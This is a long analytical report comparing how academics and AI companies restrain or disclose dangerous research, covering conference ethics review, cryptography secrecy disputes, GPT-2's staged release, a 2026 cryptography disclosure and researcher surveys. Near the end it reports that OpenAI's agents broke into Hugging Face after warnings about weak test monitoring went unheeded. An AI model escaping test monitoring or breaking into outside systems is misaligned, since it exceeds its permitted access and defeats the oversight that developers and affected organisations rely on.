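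Authors had little reason to write better impact statements, because NeurIPS told them it would not reject a paper solely for its statement. A separate ethics review had more effect. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 technically strong papers went to ethics advisers after reviewers raised concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise the statement or remove problematic data.

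NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist includes a question about whether the paper discusses negative effects on society. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the 2024 wording, which lets authors answer that their work has no such effects if they explain why. The conference rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but is less strict about how carefully authors consider the questions.

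*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its reviews. It found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared elsewhere. The authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 cases and had mainly changed the wording in 153. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases, or 17 percent, for example by removing information that identified people.

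In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. This counts against the idea that scientists restrain themselves because they value their colleagues' opinion. The study may understate the effect of the flags, though, because it could not include projects that authors abandoned. Usually only one reviewer raised the concern, and some of those reviewers may have been wrong.

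### Journals' rules on disclosing AI use

Researchers have responded similarly to a rule that has little to do with safety. Since 2023 many journals have told authors to disclose any use of AI in writing a paper. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70 percent of 5,114 leading journals had a policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate was rising, but in early 2025 there were about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. AI use also grew as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

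Some of the authors who did not disclose AI use may have broken no rule, since the method cannot distinguish light polishing from wholesale writing, and some of the policies may have been very new. But authors also have a reason not to disclose. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that readers rate a manuscript about a third of a point lower, on a five-point scale, when they learn that AI helped with it. An author who discloses bears this penalty alone, while everyone benefits from a more trustworthy literature.

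In 2026, NeurIPS required researchers submitting position papers, which argue for a point of view, to attest that they had used AI only for minor editing. The organisers checked all 969 submissions with detection software, and NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 of them and demand evidence from the researchers who had submitted another 123. Twenty-two of the rejected papers came from researchers who had denied using AI or declared nothing. Detectors make mistakes, and undisclosed AI writing isn't dangerous, so this is only indirect evidence about dangerous research. But the results suggest that academics' signed assurances need checking as much as companies' do.

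### Independent developers and community laboratories

Much less evidence exists about people who download an open-weight model, alter it and share the result. Epoch AI found 253 biological models whose developers had further trained an existing model, including 58 based on the ESM-2 family of protein models. But these developers wrote papers about their work, so journals and colleagues can still influence them to some extent. No comparable survey covers the altered models that hobbyists post online.

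Even a very responsible group of hobbyists could not offer much protection, because it takes only one person to release a model without its safeguards. If 1,000 people independently altered a model and each had a 99.9 percent chance of leaving its safeguards in place, the chance that all of them did so would be only about 37 percent. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, are the closest thing to gatekeepers. They could require a statement of risks or remove a dangerous model, but the developer could post it somewhere else.

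Community biology laboratories seem to manage safety better. Sundaram reports that they have a shared code of ethics and add codes of practice for their own premises. The president of the American Biological Safety Association helped write their biosafety handbook, which even covers work with children at festivals. Sundaram also thinks that members are more alert to safety because they help run the laboratories.

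These laboratories have an advantage over online groups because their managers control access to the shared benches and freezers that hobbyists need, and can turn a careless member away. Someone altering a model at home needs only a computer. The laboratories must also obey national biosafety law, so their codes are not the only reason members behave well. Nobody has published figures on how closely members follow the codes.

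### Whether openness makes models safer

Academic developers often argue that openness is a safeguard, because outsiders can examine a public model and find its faults. UW Medicine gives this as a reason for doing the research in the open. The pledge says that the benefits of sharing methods strongly outweigh the risks, and that nobody should exaggerate dangers as an excuse for limiting open science.

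The argument for openness is sound for errors and hidden biases. It also applies to oversight, since Epoch AI could count safeguards only because developers had published their work, and Epoch AI says it knows little about the models drug companies build for themselves. But a model that is good at designing toxins has no fault for outsiders to find, because it is working as intended. If they do discover the danger, they cannot undo the release, and if they publish the discovery, others may learn which model to use. Openness is therefore a better safeguard for models with modest abilities than for the few that could help someone cause an epidemic. The pledge partly reflects this, since it allows limits on access when a developer finds a serious risk that nobody can resolve. A staged release, which gives trusted testers access first, would keep some of the benefit of outside scrutiny.

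### Data that would settle the comparison

A fair comparison would match university and company models that could do similar harm. Assessors could rate each model's danger without knowing who built it, and others could record whether the developer had assessed the risks, added safeguards or limited access. Much of the necessary data already exists, and Epoch AI shares its unpublished data on safeguards with researchers who have a legitimate reason to see it.

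The main difficulty in comparing companies with universities is that there are too few models. If 30 percent of companies' more dangerous models had safeguards and 15 percent of universities' did, researchers would need about 120 models from each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Epoch AI considers only 72 of the models in its survey notable, including the frontier language models. To study independent developers, researchers could randomly sample altered models from a hosting site and test whether the original safeguards still work.

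Funders could also run an experiment in which they offer a trained safety tester to a randomly chosen half of a group of university laboratories, then compare the models that all the laboratories release over the next two years. If safeguards became much more common in the laboratories with a tester, a lack of staff would explain the low rates so far better than indifference would. If nothing changed, the norm of openness or a lack of interest would be a likelier explanation, and making safeguards a condition of grants might work better than offering help.

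## Who withholds dangerous findings, and how

Academics who publish their models openly and AI companies that keep theirs private may both be doing what benefits them anyway. A scientist who withholds a dangerous result usually gives up credit for it, though the H5N1 groups avoided this loss by publishing their main results during their pause. A company may gain by hiding a result from competitors, whether or not the result is dangerous. Withholding a result is therefore better evidence of restraint when a university scientist does it than when a company does.

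Suppose that one in ten developers in each group would withhold a certain finding because it is dangerous, and that the rest ignore the danger. If the rest keep a fraction *u* of their findings to themselves for other reasons, the chance that a silent developer is holding back for safety is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*u*).

In an invented example, one finding in ten is dangerous, and scientists and companies are equally conscientious, withholding every dangerous one. If scientists also withhold 5 percent of their harmless findings and companies withhold 80 percent of theirs, the chance that a withheld finding is dangerous is 69 percent for a scientist and 12 percent for a company.

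Companies may withhold information for both safety and competitive reasons. OpenAI cited both in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which left out the model's size and training methods. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI would have withheld these details for safety alone.

### The warning to academic cryptographers

Both academics and companies in cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, have had to decide whether to withhold findings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and breaks foreign codes, had little academic competition until the 1970s. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine, the NSA considered the technique classified,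 although Diffie and Hellman had found it without using any secret material.

In July 1977 a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), Joseph Meyer, warned the institute by letter that publishing work like Hellman's papers, which it had published, might break the law on arms exports. He added that speakers at a symposium planned for October could be prosecuted. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

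Hellman had tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer advised him that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him if necessary, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig wanted to present their own papers, but after talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The government took no action.

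The episode shows that scientists will publish under some legal risk, but the people best placed to judge the danger disagreed about whether publication or silence would cause more harm. Hellman had designed codes that protected people. The NSA feared that foreign governments would use them and that it could then no longer read their messages. Hellman answered that weak commercial codes also threatened national security, because businesses were starting to depend on computers.

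### The voluntary review

Inman wanted more legal power. Technology Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* quotes him as saying that others feared the government had too much control over cryptography, but "my concern is that the government has too little". He had a bill drafted to restrict cryptographic research, but it had no chance in Congress. Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms export rules to stop publications was unconstitutional, as Pierce (1984) recounts in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*.

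The government could, however, order inventors to keep their inventions secret. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device secret or face up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no justification and did not say whether he could appeal. After protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

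In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review by the NSA but rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought clearance to see classified evidence.

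They recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time, and the agency would quickly return it with any requests for changes or delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. An author who lost the appeal could still publish.

Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He argued in a minority report that nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge about actual code systems. He also feared, reasonably, that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), a television news programme, reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily.

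In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the cryptographers' agreement with the NSA to the NIH rules on recombinant DNA. But the biologists on NIH's committee could assess the hazards themselves, while cryptographers had to trust the NSA because only the agency knew which codes a paper might endanger.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with both outcomes. The field then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share of them must have taken part. But authors chose which papers to submit, so the two objections do not show how many sensitive papers there were. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" discovery could still become public, since a journal would already have the manuscript.

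A dispute at Xerox in 1989 confirmed that the scheme could not contain a paper once copies were circulating. Merkle, who now worked there, had written a paper on fast encryption methods that did not need expensive equipment. Markoff (1989) reported in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that Xerox had shown the paper to the government while applying for an export licence, and that the NSA had asked the company not to publish it. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. One of the colleagues Merkle had asked for comments gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites on a computer network.

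Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, wrote that Xerox had held the paper back because the NSA threatened to stop buying from one of its divisions. Xerox's head of research called it a business decision unrelated to pressure from the agency. Neither of them said that Xerox withheld the paper because the company judged it dangerous.

At the time, the NSA said it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received. Accounts of how the scheme ended differ. Pierce declared it a failure as early as 1984 and wanted a law to replace it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. These accounts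 are compatible if the NSA kept accepting papers after most authors had stopped sending them. A few dozen colleagues could maintain such an arrangement more easily than a large industry could.

The NSA also exerted influence in stronger ways, by reviewing grant applications to the National Science Foundation and pressing for a shorter key in the official encryption standard. In its internal history, the agency complains that it missed a chance to oppose the grant that supported RSA, now one of the most widely used codes on the internet, because the application was too vague.

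More secrecy might have done more harm than good. Inman later said that foreign governments had taken up the new methods more slowly, and intelligence had suffered less damage, than he had feared. By 2014 he was worried about the theft of American secrets from poorly protected computers. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he had the decision to make again, he would ask how soon strong encryption could be available.

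### Giving a vendor time to repair a flaw

Computer security researchers have a more durable norm, called coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has repaired it or a deadline has passed. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014. By Google's count in mid-2019, makers had repaired about 96 percent of the flaws in time.

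University researchers and company employees both follow this norm of delaying publication. They give up little by doing so, because they still publish later under their own names, much as Breit had promised the fission physicists in 1940. Outsiders eventually see the flaw, the repair and the dates, so they can check what happened.

The deadline pressures software makers to fix flaws they might ignore if the flaws stayed secret. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Never publishing a flaw could therefore put users in more danger than publishing it.

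Waiting is risky because somebody else may find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7 percent of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data, estimated that 15 to 20 percent have a second discoverer within a year. If a fraction *ρ* is rediscovered each year, the chance that a flaw stays secret for *t* years is

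(1 − *ρ*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

The risk of rediscovery over 90 days is about 1 percent on the lower estimate and 5 percent on the higher. Over ten years it rises to 44 or 89 percent. Delaying disclosure briefly is worthwhile when a maker can repair the flaw in weeks, but secrecy is much less reliable when the repair takes years.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, though it created a profit-making arm the next month. It published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

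Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading fear through the press while preventing scientists from reproducing its work. Others argued that a well-funded propagandist could rebuild the model, while academics without much computing power could not study its faults or learn to detect its output. OpenAI had published the method and received credit for it, so it gave up less than a scientist who withholds a whole paper.

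Outsiders could get around OpenAI's secrecy by building their own version of GPT-2. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released a model of the same size. They estimated that anyone could repeat their work for about $50,000 in computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to rebuild GPT-2 but decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI and others. He thought that releasing it would set a bad example for more dangerous models.

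OpenAI said in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. This does not show that delaying the full model's release worked, because there was no conspicuous misuse after Gokaslan and Cohen released their replica either. The model may have been too weak to be worth misusing. During the delay, outside partners did study whether readers believed its output and whether software could detect it.

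AI companies still release some abilities in stages. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement reporting that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for cryptography that resists quantum computers.

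Anthropic's earlier conduct makes this silence more informative than most corporate secrecy. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks. One greatly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published a third result, an attack on some of the newer codes, but carrying it out would need an impossibly large quantum computer. So Anthropic normally publishes such findings, and gains attention by doing so, but it withheld the ones that concerned cryptography now in use. In the earlier formula, its *u* for cryptography seems to be low.

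The companies still got some of the credit, because people learned that their models could do this. A mathematician who announced a great theorem but withheld the proof would get very little credit, because colleagues would want to check the proof.

The government's part in the decision is unclear. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop such research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had told the government about similar but lesser progress. VandeHei writes that the discussions began in the summer and that it is uncertain whether every company stopped. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the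 work. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed the reports that it had requested a pause.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argued against a slowdown the day before the joint statement. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, since experts need time to assess it and prepare defences. But she thinks that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. People come to trust codes that survive attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

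The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support Goldwasser's argument, because they suggest that others with similar models could soon follow. Her argument is weaker against the fear of theft, since an adversary years behind could catch up by stealing an attack that the research had produced. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her in their statement, have an interest in continuing their work, and the NSA both makes and breaks codes.

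If the agency did ask for a pause, the companies responded much as Hellman had in 1977, by defending the research itself. Unlike him, they withheld the results. But they had found ways to attack codes that people already relied on, and most academic cryptographers would also report such attacks privately first, so the case does not show that companies are more restrained than professors. It is also not purely self-governance. VandeHei describes the NSA's examination of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

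### Checking a secret

The public cannot check the main claims in the joint statement. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they withheld the exact dates of discovery. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies when it called on 2 December for faster encryption upgrades. This suggests that the agency took the findings seriously, but outsiders still cannot check the mathematics or the companies' timing.

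A company could prove more without revealing its method. A post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys. To keep the code private, a company could instead run the attack on new test keys supplied by outsiders and return the answers. Partial attacks, which only make codebreaking somewhat faster, are harder to verify, and experts may have to read the argument.

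Companies could also prove when they made a discovery that they kept secret. On the day of discovery, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of its write-up. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that reveals nothing useful about its contents. If the company released the write-up years later, anyone could confirm that it matched the hash.

### How long secrets last

British government mathematicians devised public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and told nobody outside the intelligence services until 1997. Academics reinvented it in the meantime. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, points out that the British did not see its value for managing keys or signing documents because they were thinking about military needs.

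In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing how they encrypt slightly different messages. IBM designed its own cipher, which became the US standard, to resist the technique, and kept the technique secret after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and in 1994 IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed that the company had already known about it. The secrecy protected an advantage for American codebreakers, but it also left other designers unaware of the danger. In 1987, for example, researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher that the technique could break.

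| Finding | Who withheld it | Who else could judge the decision | How long before others found or released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, 1970–74 | British intelligence | Nobody outside government | Two to six years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM | The NSA | About 16 years |
| Full GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Research partners | Six months, for a model of the same size |
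| Merkle's encryption paper, 1989 | Xerox | Reviewers, one of whom leaked it | Months |
| Weaknesses announced in December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | The US government | Each company found weaknesses separately; nobody else had published them by early December |

IBM's secret lasted longest, at a time when few people outside governments studied codebreaking. Its case is a poor guide to how long a secret would last in 2026, when several companies have similar models that can search for attacks. Announcing that a weakness exists also makes rediscovery more likely, because others then know the search is worthwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this effect by not naming the algorithms, but could not remove it.

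The repair will also be slow, because a flaw in the mathematics of a code affects everyone who uses it and cannot be fixed by a single maker, as a browser flaw can. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to replace their vulnerable systems over several years, now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Other organisations may take longer. If there were a 50 percent chance each year that another group would find the weaknesses, the chance of keeping them secret through a three-year replacement would be only 12.5 percent. Even perfect secrecy about the method would not protect messages that an adversary had already recorded, because those messages would still be in the old code.

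### Evidence that withholding reduced harm

A lack of known attacks would be weak evidence that the companies were right to keep quiet. The weaknesses may be too expensive to exploit, and a government that could read its rivals' messages would hide it. It would be more informative to compare when another group found the same weaknesses with when most important systems had stopped using the affected codes. If replacement came first, secrecy probably prevented some harm. If a rival published an attack in spring 2027, while most banks were still exposed, secrecy would have protected them for only a few months.

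Those months must be weighed against the time defenders lost. According to VandeHei, the secret was kept for months before the NSA's public warning on 2 December. An earlier warning, even without details, might have started the replacement sooner. But Caputo and colleagues report that the week's conflicting warnings confused even cybersecurity experts and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. A premature warning could have caused the same confusion before anyone had instructions to follow. If the companies eventually publish their dated records, those would show how much of the delay was spent preparing the instructions.

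Software flaws allow a cleaner test of secrecy because there are thousands of them. A coordinating body could randomly give vendors 60 or 120 days to repair flaws of similar severity, then count the attacks before and after publication. Extra secrecy would have helped if longer deadlines led to fewer attacks in total, and done harm if vendors merely took longer while attackers found more of the flaws.

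To compare scientists with companies, researchers would need to know about both harmless and dangerous findings. They could ask university groups and AI companies to register the cryptographic attacks they discover with a trusted body, which would record how dangerous each one was before its finder decided whether to publish. A company would be showing restraint if it published nearly all its harmless attacks and withheld the dangerous ones, but only protecting its business if it kept both kinds secret at the same rate.

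## Attitudes to safety rules in universities and companies

Scientists who quietly abandon a dangerous project leave almost no record, and outsiders can infer little about employees' views from a company's secrecy. Researchers have therefore asked scientists which safety rules they support and whether they have changed their own work. Agreeing with a rule in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice, so the answers are weak evidence of conduct, but they are better evidence of whether people in universities and companies hold different beliefs. Company staff have also written open letters, resigned and talked to reporters, and these episodes show how much employees can change when their employer disagrees.

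### Life scientists and dual-use research

The best-known survey of biologists is the National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009). In 2007 the council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 life scientists among the association's members. About 16 percent completed it, or 20 percent including partial answers, and most respondents were academics.

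Of the 1,744 people who answered the question, 260 (15 percent) reported acting on a concern about dual-use research although no rule required them to. Some had broken off collaborations, dropped projects or kept results to themselves. Scientists made many of these changes while designing the research or choosing partners, so journal editors would never have known about them. A few respondents described foreigners as a security risk, which suggests that some of them were avoiding certain people more than certain experiments.

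The National Research Council warned against applying the survey results to all American life scientists, because those who worked with dangerous pathogens may have been more likely to reply. If none of the scientists who did not reply had acted, the share of the whole sample that had acted would be 2.6 percent.

| Proposal | Respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| The lead scientist makes the first assessment of a project's dual-use potential | 87% |
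| Scientific societies have codes of conduct for dual-use research | 82% |
| Funders require applicants to attest that they have considered dual use | 60% |
| Tighter limits on access to certain pathogens and toxins | 47% |
| Scientists take an oath | 38% |
| Greater federal oversight | 26% |
| Restrictions on publishing findings with dual-use potential | 21% |

Respondents mostly favoured rules that left the decision to scientists and opposed limits on what they could publish. These answers could reflect a sense of responsibility, as supporters of self-governance can argue, or a dislike of regulation. Two-thirds of respondents did not know whether their own societies had a code covering dual-use research. Their support for attestations is stronger evidence of responsibility, because attestations would have meant extra work and a possible penalty. The US government imposed a similar requirement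 in July 2026.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences. The survey, published in 2021, received 524 responses, a rate of 17 percent. Respondents most trusted international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. About two-thirds wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority.

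*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey from the summer of 2024, to which 99,516 people were invited. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only 4.3 percent of those invited were included in the final analysis. Of the respondents analysed, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 11 percent named malicious use, 7 percent jobs and 3 percent a threat to humanity's existence. The respondents answered two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and might answer differently now.

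An earlier report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found a sense among researchers that AI's development was inevitable. Researchers who believe this have less reason to hold back, because they expect someone else to do the work anyway.

The headline figures combine university and company researchers, although O'Donovan and colleagues expected answers to vary with employers' incentives. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States separated the two groups. About 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40 percent of those at private companies.

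Pew also found that experts and the public both wanted more regulation, whereas only a quarter of the life scientists had wanted more federal oversight. This difference may have more to do with how much regulation the two professions already had than with their character. Biologists in 2007 worked under the NIH Guidelines and federal controls on dangerous pathogens, while AI developers in 2024 faced hardly any federal rules written for them.

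A newer survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), adds little because only 33 of its respondents were industry professionals, and it combined them with 69 academics into one group of practitioners. Even in a random sample, a result of 50 percent among 33 people would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 17 percentage points.

In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and believing that its largest model had subjective experience. Support for the project was 56 percent among those told that there were safeguards, 22 percent among those told that there were none, and 54 percent among those told nothing about safeguards. The researchers cared about safeguards when they were mentioned, but otherwise seem to have given the company the benefit of the doubt. The question concerned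 the treatment of an AI system, so they might react differently to a danger to people.

### Why employers and attitudes go together

Pew's gap could exist even if no researcher had ever changed their mind. If half of 200 graduates distrust AI companies, and 40 of the distrustful graduates and 60 of the others take company jobs, then 40 percent of the company researchers will be distrustful, compared with 60 percent of those who stay in universities. There is some evidence that people sort themselves in this way. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed about 400 doctoral students in science and engineering for a 2010 study, and found that those who wanted academic careers cared more about publishing and choosing their own research than those who preferred industry. But students who value that freedom are not necessarily more cautious.

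Employers may also change people's views. New staff learn from colleagues which risks to take seriously, and they hear the company's reasons for going ahead more often than its critics' objections. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning publicly in September 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes his opinion that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race". If Coxon is right, the two companies have different cultures, but this may be because Anthropic hired people who were already worried. One former employee's impressions are not enough to tell whether working there changed their views.

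Respondents' interests may also influence their answers. A company researcher who calls the industry irresponsible is criticising colleagues and perhaps putting the value of their own shares at risk. A professor who says the same thing risks much less, and may benefit if the government responds with more funding for university research. Anonymity removes the fear of punishment, but people still like to think well of the work they have chosen.

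These explanations have different consequences for self-governance. If people mainly choose employers that suit them, a company could become more cautious by hiring different people. If companies mainly shape their staff's attitudes, cautious recruits will not stay cautious for long. If respondents are protecting their position, company researchers may be more worried than surveys suggest.

### The movement of researchers into companies

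The attitudes of company staff matter more as research moves out of universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. The share of the largest AI models built by companies rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

Early biotechnology companies relied on academic scientists, some of whom kept their university posts or later returned to them. Herbert Boyer remained a professor at UCSF after he co-founded Genentech in 1976, and Genentech attracted young scientists partly by letting them publish. Walter Gilbert co-founded Biogen in 1978 and gave up his Harvard post a few years later to run it, but eventually returned to Harvard. Founders who kept a university laboratory still had to satisfy grant reviewers and the university's biosafety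 committee. This arrangement also brought commercial motives into universities, as in UCSF's dealings with Genentech.

Some AI researchers have worked for a university and a company at the same time. Yann LeCun, for instance, kept his professorship at New York University while he led AI research at Meta. But most people who join an AI company leave the university altogether, and they no longer need a public grant or a journal's approval. Unlike doctors, they also have no licence that a professional body could withdraw for misconduct. Any professional norms that survive inside AI companies do so mostly because employees are willing to press their managers to follow them.

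### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying AI to Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. The number of signatories later passed 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

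The protest by Google employees had made the company give up both a contract and a line of business. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, after almost seven years. The protest did not create a lasting norm in the industry either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

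### The right to warn

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They asked companies not to enforce agreements forbidding criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. A few weeks earlier, the journalist Kelsey Piper had revealed that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report and before the letter appeared.

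OpenAI adopted a public policy on raising concerns that October. Other developers were slower to publish theirs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI reported that they had policies but kept them private, while Z.ai preferred not to answer. Since January 2026, California's transparency law has protected some employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter probably contributed to these changes, as did press coverage and pressure from legislators.

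### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

A channel for warnings is useful only if somebody acts on them. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives wanted the tests to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI's systems had also produced warnings, and Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

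An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for reporting concerns and has slowed some of its research, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the story. But a better channel would not have helped, because the warnings had reached the people in charge. Members of the laboratory at UCSF knew of a breach in 1977 and did not formally report it, whereas two people at OpenAI did speak up. The executives could overrule them because no outsider knew.

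### The statement of July 2026

After the break-in, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total soon passed 1,200 (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to stop. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the statement was not a protest by staff against management.

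Of the 1,134 signatories in an early count, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter withheld their names even though executives at their own companies had signed, which suggests that many employees still saw some risk in speaking out.

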